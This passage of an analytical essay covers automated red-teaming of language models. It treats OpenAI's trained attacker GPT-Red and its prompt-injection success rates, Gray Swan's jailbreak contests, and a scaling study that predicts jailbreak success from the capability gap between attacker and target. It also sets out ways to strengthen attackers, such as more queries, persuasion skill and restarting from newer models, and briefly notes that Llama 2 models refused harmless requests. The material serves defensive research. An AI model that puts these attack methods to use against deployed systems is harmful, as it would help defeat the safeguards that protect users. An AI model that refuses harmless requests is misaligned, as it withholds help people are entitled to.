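The table also gives weak evidence that GPT-Red has since fallen behind. Its success rate against Astra is 0.21% per query, so 15 independent queries would produce at least one success 3% of the time, or less often if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5% in 15 attempts, even though contestants had written them months before Astra came out. For the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the table gives no such evidence, since the same calculation gives up to 44% for GPT-Red, compared with 27% for Gray Swan's attacks. The scenarios differ, and Gray Swan chose which attacks to include, so this comparison is only suggestive.

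So both explanations are probably right, but at different times. GPT-5.6 and Astra became much harder to attack with prompt injections, and by the time of Astra, GPT-Red was too weak to measure how much room for improvement remained. OpenAI describes the direct-injection test as saturated.

OpenAI used newer adversaries to check Astra before release. In one set of jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an adversary that had played no part in Astra's training, and Astra's refusal rates were high. Another test used adversaries that could adapt over several messages and were quite different from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. These results are stronger evidence than another win against GPT-Red would be. But neither system card reports the most direct test, which is to freeze the target and train a new adversary solely to beat it, as researchers did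 with KataGo.

Human attackers may become less able to fill this gap. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that skilled contestants in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have since become substantially more robust, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. In October 2026 the company opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for indirect injections. If people find these attacks harder too, a low human success rate will have the same two possible explanations as GPT-Red's low success rate.

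### Must an adversary be as capable as its target?

A fixed adversary could fall behind simply because its targets become more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with over 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The attackers were 22 open models, each fine-tuned on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would not refuse to write attacks. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

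Each attacker ran four existing jailbreak methods, in which a language model writes persuasive requests and usually revises them after seeing the replies. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues kept the success rate of the best method for each pair of attacker and target. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

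More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder targets. The gap between the two models predicted success better than the attacker's strength alone. To measure the gap, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score *p* to log-odds, logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. They then fitted a line for each target:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + *b*.

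The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For a target that scores 80%, the formula gives these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

An attacker weaker than its target can therefore still succeed sometimes, but its chances fall quickly as the gap widens. Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human attackers, whom they assigned a score of 89.8%, will become steadily less effective as models surpass them.

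Capability predicts robustness only roughly. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers far better than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues think intensive safety training explains this, and note that the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests. The GPT-5.6 family is another exception. Its cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, are generally less capable than Sol, yet TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded slightly less often against them (3.32% and 2.94%) than against Sol (3.77%). A less capable agent may sometimes fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, which would look like resistance. Even so, a capability gap cannot be the main reason GPT-Red did badly against this family.

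Panfilov and colleagues point out that the curve also leaves out adversaries with special training. If training turns a weak model into a strong attacker, its MMLU-Pro score will understate what it can do. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 started from the same weights, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder data-theft scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues add, however, that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. OpenAI's pool of targets was meant to solve this problem too.

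### What can make up for lower capability

The simplest way to compensate is to give the adversary more queries. Suppose it succeeds on 0.21% of its queries, as GPT-Red did against Astra, and learns by comparing groups of 16 attempts. With one query per attempt, all 16 would fail about 97% of the time, leaving the adversary nothing to learn from. With 50 independent queries per attempt, up to 10% of attempts would find an attack that works, and as few as 19% of groups would fail completely. The true figures would be less favourable, because an attack that worked once in testing must work again when the adversary submits it.

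Better feedback matters less when the adversary gets more tries. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and changed the model that judged their drafts. A better judge picked stronger attacks when only the top-ranked draft counted. When any of the 25 drafts could count, the choice of judge made almost no difference, because a better judge did not improve the drafts. In their experiments, a more capable attacker helped more than a more capable judge.

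Attack success also correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with scores on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and on understanding how others think, though a correlation with multiple-choice scores is weak evidence for this. If they are right, a model might lag behind its target in mathematics or coding and still attack it well.

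Extra compute can help either the attacker or the target. Panfilov and colleagues cite research showing that attacks succeed more often with more attempts, and less often when the target spends more compute on reasoning. They also cite Howe and colleagues, who studied adversarial training and concluded that attackers gain more from extra compute than defenders do. That conclusion is more encouraging for developers who want to find a target's weaknesses than for those who want to remove them all.

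An Anthropic experiment suggests that a less capable model can at least help to repair a more capable one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked Sonnet 5 to fix its alignment failures. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best solution used just over 2,000 training examples. Sonnet 5 could run an experiment, measure the result and try again, much as GPT-Red does with its drafts. But Anthropic could already measure the failures Sonnet 5 was fixing, whereas an adversary has to find unknown ones.

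### Restarting from the newest model

Developers can also close the capability gap by starting a new adversary from their newest model. AlphaStar's exploiters either went back to the same imitation-trained network or kept what they had learned. With language models, the starting point improves each time the developer trains a better model.

Panfilov and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how often this is necessary. An adversary that scores 85% would succeed 31% of the time against a target with the same score. If the target's successor scored 87%, the rate would fall to 25%, and if a later model scored 95%, it would fall to 5%. The adversary could therefore fall one model behind without becoming much less effective, but not several. These figures are for attackers without special training, and near the top of the scale a small error in either score changes the prediction considerably.

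OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described how the company used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. Over the six months before it published its work on GPT-Red, OpenAI trained a series of stronger adversaries and used them in training each new production model. Wallace and colleagues expect this to become a cycle in which more robust models provide better training for adversaries, which in turn make the next models more robust. Attack success fell steadily from each target to the next, which shows that the adversaries are making models more robust. To confirm that more robust models also produce better adversaries, OpenAI would have to show that an adversary started from a newer model and trained against Astra can break it substantially more often than GPT-Red does.

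Restarting from a copy of the target also has drawbacks. The copy may share the target's blind spots, as may have happened with the adversary that started as a copy of KataGo. A model with thorough safety training will also tend to refuse to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues removed such refusals with few resources, but Microsoft's experiments showed that a model without refusals can still be a poor attacker.

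The largest drawback is the compute required. GPT-Red's training used about as much as the reinforcement learning of a production model, and a developer would need that much again for every release. Starting from the previous adversary would take less compute and preserve the attacks it had already learned, but the new adversary would keep the older model's capabilities and habits. Developers could instead run the old adversary alongside a new one and train the new one on the old one's successful attacks, though it might then learn to look for the same weaknesses.
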